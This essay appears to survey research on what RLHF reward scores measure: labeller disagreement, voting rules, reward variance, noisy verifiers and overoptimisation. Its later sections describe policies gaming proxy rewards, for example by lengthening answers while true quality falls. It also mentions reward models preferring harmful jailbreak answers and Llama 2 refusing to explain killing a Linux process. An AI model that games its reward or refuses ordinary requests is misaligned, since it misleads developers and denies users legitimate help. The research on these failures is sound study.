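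Comparing the two parts of PPE, correctness and human preference, is more informative. Frick and colleagues conclude that the two do not necessarily align, although they built the correctness part on the assumption that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer. In Wang, He and colleagues' comparison, two 8-billion-parameter models rank differently on the two parts. OffsetBias, whose developers designed its training data to reduce biases such as favoring longer answers, scored 64.1 on correctness and 59.2 on preference, while FsfairX scored 61.1 and 63.1. If both parts tested the same quality, the model that did better on one would usually do better on the other. The differences are only a few points, and the strongest models lead on both parts, so correctness and preference clearly overlap, but they are not the same thing.

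### Reward models and older metrics

Researchers were building automatic measures of text quality long before RLHF, especially for translation and summarisation. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), Gehrmann argues that reward models do the same job. By Gehrmann's count, fewer than 10% of the citations in either field are to work in the other, and this separation has led each field to repeat the other's mistakes.

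Gehrmann tested the argument on a benchmark where the task is to pick the translation that human evaluators had rated higher. No one had tried a standard translation metric on it, so Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, on the harder half of the data. The other column gives the better score from two much larger language models, GPT-4o and Aya Expanse 32B.

| Translation | CometKiwi | Better language model |
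|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86 | 80 |
| English to German | 68 | 69 |
| German to English | 59 | 71 |
| Chinese to English | 59 | 77 |

The old metric won clearly in one translation direction, roughly tied in another and lost badly for translation into English. The second experiment used human judgements of whether a news article supports a summary of it. A model trained on judgements from the same dataset beat every general language model Gehrmann prompted, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gehrmann acknowledges that part of this advantage may come from having learned the habits of that dataset's annotators.

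The paper's title slightly overstates what these experiments show, because the language models were judges working from a written prompt, and none was a scalar reward model trained on preference pairs. The results do show that a small model built to measure one well-defined property can match or beat a far larger general judge, at least on some tasks.

The more serious difficulty Gehrmann raises for the quality view is that a reward model's target depends partly on its developer's policies, such as which requests to refuse. Two developers may therefore want different scores for the same answer, whereas different organisations can agree on the narrow target of a translation metric. For this reason, Gehrmann doubts that general-purpose benchmarks can show which reward model is better.

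### Equal accuracy and construct validity

Suppose two thermometers are each wrong by one degree. One reads too high on cold days and too low on hot days, and the other does the reverse. They would score the same on an accuracy test, even though they respond to temperature differently and their readings differ by two degrees on both cold and hot days.

*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) shows this situation with real data. Two simple models estimated air temperature from humidity and two chemical sensors, with a different pair of sensors for each model. On data from a later period, they had similar errors and were about equally well calibrated. Adding noise to their inputs harmed both to a similar degree. The models were interchangeable by these usual tests, but the gap between their estimates changed systematically with the true temperature, so the reading depended on which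 model was used.

The underlying idea is construct validity, or whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. Žliobaitė proposes a requirement called measurement stability, under which models trained in equally legitimate ways to measure the same quantity should agree, apart from harmless differences of scale. For reward models, this would mean comparing the gaps between scores, since the Bradley-Terry loss leaves the zero point arbitrary. Accuracy cannot establish such agreement, because two reward models that are each right on 80% of pairs could disagree with each other on as many as 40% of them.

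Published RM-Bench results contain a case similar to Žliobaitė's experiment, which did not involve reward models. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B averaged 72.2 and InternLM2-20B averaged 72.1. On Easy comparisons, where style favours the right answer, the NVIDIA model led by 92.2 to 79.4. On Hard comparisons, InternLM2 led by 62.8 to 47.8. The averages are nearly identical even though the two models' scores respond to different mixtures of style and content.

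Agreement between models would not prove the quality view either. In Gehrmann's summary experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while the human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the two models rely on similar features of the text. They could agree because both are right or because they share a bias.

A model that fails the stability test can still be useful for ranking and prediction, but Žliobaitė suggests calling its outputs predictive proxies instead of measurements. The distinction makes little practical difference for maths problems, because when two reward models disagree, the known answer shows which one is wrong. If they disagree about which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, only another person's preference can settle the disagreement.

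## The view that the score records certain people's preferences

Two people can disagree about which poem is better without either being mistaken. According to the second view of the reward score, many of the judgements labellers make are like this. On this view, the score describes how a particular group of people would vote, so it depends on who was in the group and how the training procedure combined their votes.

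The same labels can fit both views. If 69% of labels favour answer A, each labeller may have a 69% chance of noticing that A is better, as the quality view holds, or 69% of labellers may always prefer A while the other 31% always prefer B. In the second case, more labels would only give a more precise estimate of each group's size. Developers often collect one label per pair, as OpenAI did for most of InstructGPT's comparisons, and such data cannot distinguish the two cases.

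### What labellers disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets for which they had every labeller's judgement. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers with four labels each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people rated each answer's helpfulness. Excluding pairs where everyone's preference was slight, labellers favoured different answers on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded possible reasons for the disagreement, allowing several per pair.

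| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements between labellers involve individual taste or unclear requests. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One chatbot answered in 356 words and the other in 53, and which answer is better depends on how much the reader wants to know. Disagreements caused by errors fit the quality view best, because one labeller may have missed a mistake that another caught. However, assigning causes requires judgement, and the three researchers who did it agreed only moderately with one another.

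In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let people accept several answers to a prompt instead of choosing one. Their example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. In their study, three Malaysian participants judged three answers to each of 107 prompts on locally contentious topics. On 79% of the prompts, more than one answer was acceptable to at least two of the three participants.

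That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and accepting that many at random would have given the same result on about 80% of prompts. Their written reasons are more informative. Chua and colleagues found coherent local, practical or cultural viewpoints behind answers that a single-winner vote would have discarded.

If a score records a population's preferences, the gap in score between two answers should be small when people are divided over them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley-Terry models on every individual label and checking whether small gaps identified the divided pairs. The models got 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One possible reason is that people often divide over answers that differ in obvious ways, such as length, and those differences can also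 produce large gaps in score.

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found a related weakness in reward scores. They may depend on who the labellers were, but they poorly reflect how much those labellers disagreed. Three annotators estimated how ten people would split on each of 150 pairs. A public reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates when the prompt had one correct answer, and 0.57 when it had several.

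### Experts and crowdworkers

MultiPref also lets researchers compare two groups of labellers on the same items. Two crowdworkers and two experts, screened by the dataset's creators, judged each of its 10,461 comparisons between answers from six chatbots, using a five-point scale that allowed ties. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested what difference it makes which group supplies the labels.

The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, so an expert "majority" would often depend on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. Jha's main analysis therefore uses only the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The two groups still gave different labels on 23.6% of these items. In most of these cases one group chose a tie, but on 9.2% of items the groups named opposite winners.

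These items are probably easier than the rest, so Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum. On 246 similar items from another dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5%. Each group's verdict in MultiPref comes from only two people, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between individuals rather than between experts and crowdworkers in general.

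Despite all this, the experts and crowdworkers ranked the six chatbots in the same order. A chatbot's rank depends on its average result over thousands of comparisons, and most reversals cancelled out. Switching from experts to crowdworkers moved each chatbot's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbours swap places only if their shifts differ by more than the gap between their win rates. The difference between shifts has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points.

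If six chatbots are evenly spaced over the range of win rates in MultiPref, neighbours are 4 points apart. Each neighbouring pair then has about a 6% chance of swapping, and the chance that at least one of the five pairs swaps is 28%. With ten chatbots in the same range, neighbours are 2.2 points apart, each pair has about a 20% chance of swapping, and the chance of at least one swap is about 86%. With twenty chatbots, at least one swap is almost certain.

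The exact percentages are rough. Jha also gives one closely matched pair in the real ranking a 38% chance of swapping, although resampling the items changed the whole ranking only 28% of the time. These figures are inconsistent, since any swap changes the ranking. The general point does not depend on the exact numbers, because adding chatbots to the same range makes the gaps between them smaller.

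Reward models learn from individual items, so these differences affect them more than they affect the ranking. Random reversals can still cancel out, but systematic ones do not. If experts usually prefer more technical answers than crowdworkers do, a reward model trained on the experts' choices will score answers differently from one trained on the crowdworkers'. Jha expects reward models to reflect the disagreement but did not train any to test this.

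Jha tested three language models as judges. All three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, and the reasons remain unclear. A judge's measured agreement with humans therefore depends partly on which people the benchmark's creators hired.

### Training as a voting rule

When labellers disagree, the training loss combines their choices into one set of scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which voting rule it applies. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not in the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity or instructions.

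They proved that Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count. In an election, this rule gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. For a reward model, the Borda count of an answer is its average chance of winning a comparison:

BC(A) = average over all answers B of P(A beats B)

During training, an answer's score stops changing when its predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their total wins.

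The result can go against the majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green.

- Red gets 2 points from each of the first two people and 1 from each of the other three, for a total of 7.
- Blue gets nothing from the first two and 2 points from each of the other three, for a total of 6.
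- Green gets 1 point from each of the first two and nothing from the others, for a total of 2.

Red wins the count, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these preferences gives scores of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green, with these predictions:

| Comparison | People who prefer the first colour | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
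| Red or blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |

The model gets every comparison wrong by 18 points, but its total for each colour is right. Red gains because everyone prefers it to green. Without green, the same five people would give blue the higher score. Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed both results with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. After RLHF, the policy almost always answered red when green was an option and blue when it was not. For a chatbot, the order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers happened to sample.

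Red could be the right choice. Nobody ranks it last, while two of the five people rank blue last, and a developer might prefer an answer that everyone can accept. But An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the training objective applies this rule even when developers meant to take no position on how to combine preferences.

The rule also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the three people who like blue pretended to prefer green to red, the totals would be 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, and blue would win.

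Borda counts also don't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. In their example, 80% of the students have high incomes and would each lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about the grant, while the other 20% would each gain 20. The average student gains 3.2 units, but the answer that mentions the grant loses the vote by 80 to 20. No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. But if strong preferences had more weight, a small group with extreme views could decide the outcome.

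The quality view is compatible with the theorem under some conditions. If individual differences act like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their average benefit. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because the differences are tied to one answer and to one group of people.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of each pair of answers appearing, and a model that can give each answer any score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a 2025 result that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities if a single person labels each comparison. Developers collect many real datasets this way, so it is unclear how often the Borda result describes a reward model in practice.

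Borda counts respect unanimous preferences, but *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that Bradley-Terry training can violate unanimous preferences when the score is restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features. This restriction applies when developers freeze a language model and train only the head.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied hidden context in real data. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, labellers chose the more helpful answer in about half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the rest. A single reward model trained on both halves has no input showing which criterion the labeller used.

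To see what this does, the researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each prompt had one safe and one harmful answer, and the researchers counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how well each model predicted labellers' choices about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
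|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time. Harmful answers often do what the user asked, and this narrow kind of helpfulness can outweigh the labels about harm.

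The last two rows use the researchers' alternative, distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer. The probability of preferring A to B is then

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability, much as σ does in the Bradley-Terry model. The categorical version instead gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels.

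The range shows where labels conflict, but it helps only if it is used to choose between answers. When the researchers used the average score, the two new models gave the harmful answer the higher score 30.5% and 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard model did. Results improved when they instead judged each answer by a cautious score near the bottom of its range, which the answer would fall below only 1% of the time. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, because labels about it conflict, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher average, but its cautious score is about −2.7, compared with about −0.2 for the refusal.

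The new models could also be used to detect that the data was mixed. In the mean-and-variance version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness labels, 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness labels, and 53% when it was trained on both. The hidden context was the labelling instruction, which divides the data much more cleanly than differences between people would. The researchers also tested only which answers the reward models scored higher, and did not use those models to train a chatbot.

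### Recording the disagreement

Distributional models did less well on disagreement between labellers. When Zhang and colleagues trained the mean-and-variance version on MultiPref, it predicted only 53.3% of labellers' choices, compared with 66.3% for their best Bradley-Terry model. It was slightly better than guessing at finding pairs that labellers disagreed on, scoring 0.55 on the measure where the Bradley-Terry models scored below 0.5. Their own version, which also learned from ties and from whether a preference was slight or strong, matched Bradley-Terry accuracy and scored 0.62 at finding these pairs, which is still far from reliable.

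Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) identify one reason for the difficulty in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of the spread, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. They therefore add two labels to each answer, which record whether it passes a low and a high threshold of quality. The probabilities of passing the two thresholds give two equations, which can be solved for the mean and the standard deviation.

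In practice, these extra labels came from other reward models or from language models. A reward model trained on MultiPref with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 80.4% on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 71.7% under Bradley-Terry training. But on Chatbot Arena users' votes it scored 58.2%, compared with 59.3%. Some of the gain on RewardBench may therefore come from the stronger model's judgement of quality rather than from a better account of disagreement.

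Padmakumar and colleagues kept a single score but changed the loss so that the model learns a larger gap between two responses' scores when people are likely to agree. They estimated agreement by asking a language model to judge each pair ten times. This raised the correlation with the annotators' estimates from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several correct answers and made almost no difference on prompts with only one.

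Another option is to train several reward models, so that the share of models that score an answer higher matches the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, seven models out of ten should score A higher. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) proved that a small set of models can come close to this for a whole population, even without models that represent extreme views. In their experiments, such sets matched the split of votes better than the best possible single reward model that only picks a winner for each pair of answers.

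The models in the set do not necessarily correspond to real groups of people, because many different populations could produce the same votes. For example, if half of labellers prefer short answers and half prefer cautious ones, the totals do not show whether the same people prefer both.

### Groups, individuals and other voting rules

Developers who know who gave each label can train separate reward models for groups or individuals. This would help the students in the Pell Grant example, because a model for low-income students could give the grant information a high score. Halpern and colleagues object that people in the same demographic group often disagree sharply, and that small groups may provide too little data. They also worry that models for individuals could create echo chambers. When Zhang and colleagues reviewed the evidence that these methods work on real disagreements, they found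 it thin, because earlier studies had relied on simulated users with invented preferences.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose keeping one model and changing the voting rule to the maximal lottery. This rule gives each answer a probability, set so that no other mix of answers would win more than half of the votes against this one. An answer that beats every other by a majority gets a probability of 1. In the colour example that answer is blue, and a policy trained with a method that approximates the rule almost always answered blue, whether or not green was an option. The test used only three colours and one prompt, so it does not show how well the method handles ordinary conversations.

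Following the majority also has a drawback, since the two people who rank blue last never get an answer they prefer to it. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, shows that some drawback of this kind is unavoidable. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of ranking them can always satisfy three conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it ranks any two options without regard to the others, and it does not let one person decide everything. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies this result to RLHF.

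Some voting rules are still better than others despite the impossibility results. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, argue that which properties of a rule matter depends on the decision. They also point out that voters usually choose from a short list of candidates, whereas each labeller in RLHF sees a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and the reward model must score answers that nobody has judged. Developers therefore have to both combine people's preferences and extend them to new answers. Dai and Fleisig found that research on RLHF had concentrated almost entirely on extending them.

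### Choosing one behaviour

Defenders of a single score can reply that someone still has to decide how a shared chatbot behaves. If labellers disagree about whether it should answer a dangerous question, a range of scores describes the disagreement but does not settle it. The cautious rule that Siththaranjan and colleagues used against jailbreaks is one way to settle it, and it gives low scores a lot of influence. That may be sensible for dangerous requests, but on a political question it could let a small group block an answer that most people want.

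The reply is weaker when a chatbot can give different people different answers. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing several answers, letting users choose the model that suits them, or picking a model at random with probability proportional to its share of the votes. A person who wants short answers can have them without affecting anyone else. These options work less well for safety rules, where one user's preference may put other people at risk.

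The need for one decision also doesn't justify treating everyone who disagrees as mistaken. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, compare the problem to a court that must issue one binding ruling. The majority decides the case, but dissenting judges can publish their reasons, which later courts may use. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers likewise keep each labeller's choices instead of merging them into one label.

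Keeping the choices would let later developers combine them by a different rule, but only if the choices express real preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some choices do not, because people can be asked to choose between answers when they have no preference.

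## The view that the score is only a training signal

On the third view, a reward score is good if training on it produces a good model. A developer who wants a better chatbot may not need to decide whether the score measures quality or records preferences.

Some training algorithms suit this view because they throw away most of what the number could mean. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common alternative to PPO, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm replaces each reward r with

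A = (r − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 become about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Rewards of 101, 102, 103 and 106 give the same values, as do 10, 20, 30 and 60. Training then makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, so whether 6 was a high score doesn't matter.

Developers also mix rewards that have no common unit. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer among the things the company considers when choosing reward signals. It also explains that the signals' relative weights shape the model's behaviour. It is hard to say what a weighted sum of these would measure. Developers can sensibly adjust the weights until the model behaves well, but only if they have some way other than the combined score to judge its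 behaviour.

### Objective mismatch

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) gave an early account of how training on a reward score can go wrong. Predicting labellers' choices, raising the reward score and doing well when benchmarks or people judge the finished chatbot are three different objectives, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. Lambert and Calandra called this problem objective mismatch, a term from research on agents that learn to predict their surroundings and plan with those predictions, where the most accurate predictions do not always lead to the best plans.

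"The Alignment Ceiling" (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) traces the mismatch between reward and chatbot quality to three habits. Engineers assume that a model is improving as long as its reward is rising, evaluate chatbots on tests that cover only part of what people use them for, and assume that a reward model trained to predict which responses people prefer is also a suitable target for optimisation. One of the paper's examples is Meta's Llama 2 chatbot, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program). Training can produce a chatbot that does this even when every stage looks successful.

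### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A less accurate reward model can train the policy faster than a more accurate one. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* for the kind of algorithm that RLHF uses. The important quantity is reward variance, or how widely the scores spread over the answers the policy is likely to write.

Suppose a policy gives three answers with equal probability, and two reward models score them as follows.

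| Answer | True quality | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

The first model ranks all three pairs correctly, while the second ranks B and C in the wrong order. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the update for each answer is its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. For answer A, this is ⅓ × 0.01, or about 0.003, under the first model and ⅓ × 0.6, or 0.2, under the second. At first, average true quality rises 40 times as fast with the second model, even though it is less accurate.

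Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 50 would fix this example, and so would GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Rescaling all of a reward model's scores together does not always help, because they may be well spread over answers in general but close together on the answers a particular policy writes. Razin and colleagues proved that the minimum time needed for a given improvement scales with the variance of the scores to the power −⅓. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer.

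They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a public reward model called ArmoRM in place of human judgement. They trained some reward models on pairs of the policy's own answers, some on UltraFeedback's answers and some on a mixture. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

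| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised true reward, as ArmoRM scored it, much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed model, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to raise true reward. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with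 a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where true reward levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models and could start to fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true reward did not rise as much. Which of the four worked best also depended on the policy being trained, so no single ranking of reward models could be right for every developer.

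### Do benchmark scores predict better chatbots?

If a reward is only a training signal, the natural test is to train a policy on it, but this takes a lot of compute. Developers would like a reward model's benchmark accuracy to predict the result, and benchmark designers have begun to check whether it does. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, compares the metrics in PPE with the quality of language models after RLHF. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with the quality of trained policies than those of other benchmarks do.

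Malik and colleagues, who created the RewardBench 2 benchmark, trained policies with PPO on a range of reward models. Four good reward models, built on the same family of models as the policy, scored between 60.0 and 68.7 on the benchmark. The policies trained on them all scored between 59.5 and 60.4 on later tests, and the reward model with the highest benchmark score did not produce the best policy. Reward models built on a different base, or trained on unfamiliar prompts, scored well on the benchmark and were good at picking the best of several answers, but they produced weaker policies under PPO.

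Reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that perform about equally well on standard benchmarks. Each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

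*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA reasoning models, found that policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised their reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The larger reward model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics test. Scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, tracked reward model quality overall, but a reward model's vulnerability to this kind of exploitation affected the result more.

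Accuracy is a flawed measure of a reward model partly because it counts every mistake equally. If a reward model misjudges two answers that the policy almost never writes, training hardly changes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These versions usually predict the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy does, although the correlation can still be weak.

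### How many wrong rewards can training tolerate?

Several experiments from 2026 deliberately used faulty rewards. The rewards came from mechanical checks and language-model graders rather than reward models fitted to human preferences, but the results help show which errors matter.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the language model Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, with unit tests as the reward. They randomly selected groups of answers and inverted every test result in them, so that failed tests counted as passed and passed tests as failed. Without errors, training raised the average score on new problems from 0.49 to 0.89. The final score was within 1 percentage point of this with errors in up to 20% of groups, and about 2 points lower with errors in 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, since the true loss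 at 20% could be as much as 2.9 points. With errors in 40% of groups, the score fell sharply.

The arithmetic of GRPO explains the tolerance. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every A in it. If this happens with probability p, the average push is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

With p at 0.2, the push is 60% of its normal strength and still in the right direction. At 0.5 nothing is left.

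Other errors lowered the score more. The best score was 0.854 when 10% of individual test results were wrong and 0.891 when 10% of whole groups were wrong, although only a few runs support this comparison. The researchers also replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model.

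The random errors were new each time the policy attempted a problem, so they tended to cancel out. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied wrong answer keys, which give the same wrong reward every time. Earlier researchers had reported that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from a key in which every answer was wrong as from a correct one. Zhu and Kang checked that key and found that at least 16% of its "wrong" answers were right. After they removed these, training on the key gave 8 to 10% lower accuracy than training on correct answers, and did no better than rewarding the policy for putting any answer in a box.

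A dataset for turning questions into database queries contained ordinary human mistakes. In a sample of 600 examples, 372 needed correcting. Models trained on the uncorrected sample were 5 to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected one. Small amounts of error had little effect. A mathematics answer key with 10% wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 1.5%.

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical, legal and financial questions, using a language model to grade each answer against a rubric. They measured how well each grader agreed with three leading models, then used the same models to judge the policies trained with each grader. Graders that agreed more with the leading models did not always produce better policies. On medical questions, GPT oss 20B agreed with the leading models more than Grok 4.20 did, but its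 policy scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for Grok's. The policy trained with Gemma 4 26B, a cheap open model, scored 0.45. Across all the tests, Gemma's policies averaged 1 point below the best, and grading with Gemma cost about 99% less than grading with the leading models.

A poor enough grader still made policies worse. One with an agreement score of 0.54 out of 1 left the smallest policy well below its starting level, and another ruined a policy despite an agreement score of 0.76. The study did not test specifically for biases that a policy could exploit, and no policy had more than 8 billion parameters. It therefore supports using a cheap grader only after checking the policy it produces in a trial run.

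### The gold reward model experiment

A reward model that overrates long answers pushes the policy toward longer answers at every training step, perhaps until they are longer than any in the reward model's training data. Random errors do not push the policy in a consistent direction.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the damage grows. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels, then optimised against the proxies and tracked how the gold score changed as the proxy score rose.

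They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one, with no further training. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so it measures how far optimisation has moved the answers. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation then lowers it. Each combination of proxy and method has its own α and β.

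If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, 1.25 above its starting point. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes when choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more would lower the gold score. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula for the best-of-n gold score from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

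They connected the two constants to two kinds of error. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent random noise, both normally distributed, then picking the highest proxy score selects partly for quality and partly for noise. When quality and noise have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. This noise makes α smaller but cannot make true quality fall. The fall, and so most of β, probably comes from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, where a pattern such as "longer is better" no longer holds.

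This is also a problem for the quality view, because a reward model's accuracy before the policy is trained against it is a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers the policy gives by the end of training. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed reliable for longer. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. The larger policy did not overoptimise sooner, although only two policy sizes were tested. The gold model is also a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

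### Later work on overoptimisation

Aouad and colleagues asked how far a developer should optimise with a given amount of data. In their theory, the KL divergence should grow in line with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons raises the recommended divergence by only log 500, or about 6.2. Staying far below the recommended divergence wastes information in the labels, and going far beyond it risks overoptimisation.

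DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

The rise and fall is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that still ranks answers perfectly because it is wrong by the same amount on every one. It also describes a 2025 analysis of best-of-n and similar methods in which true quality could rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall before recovering.

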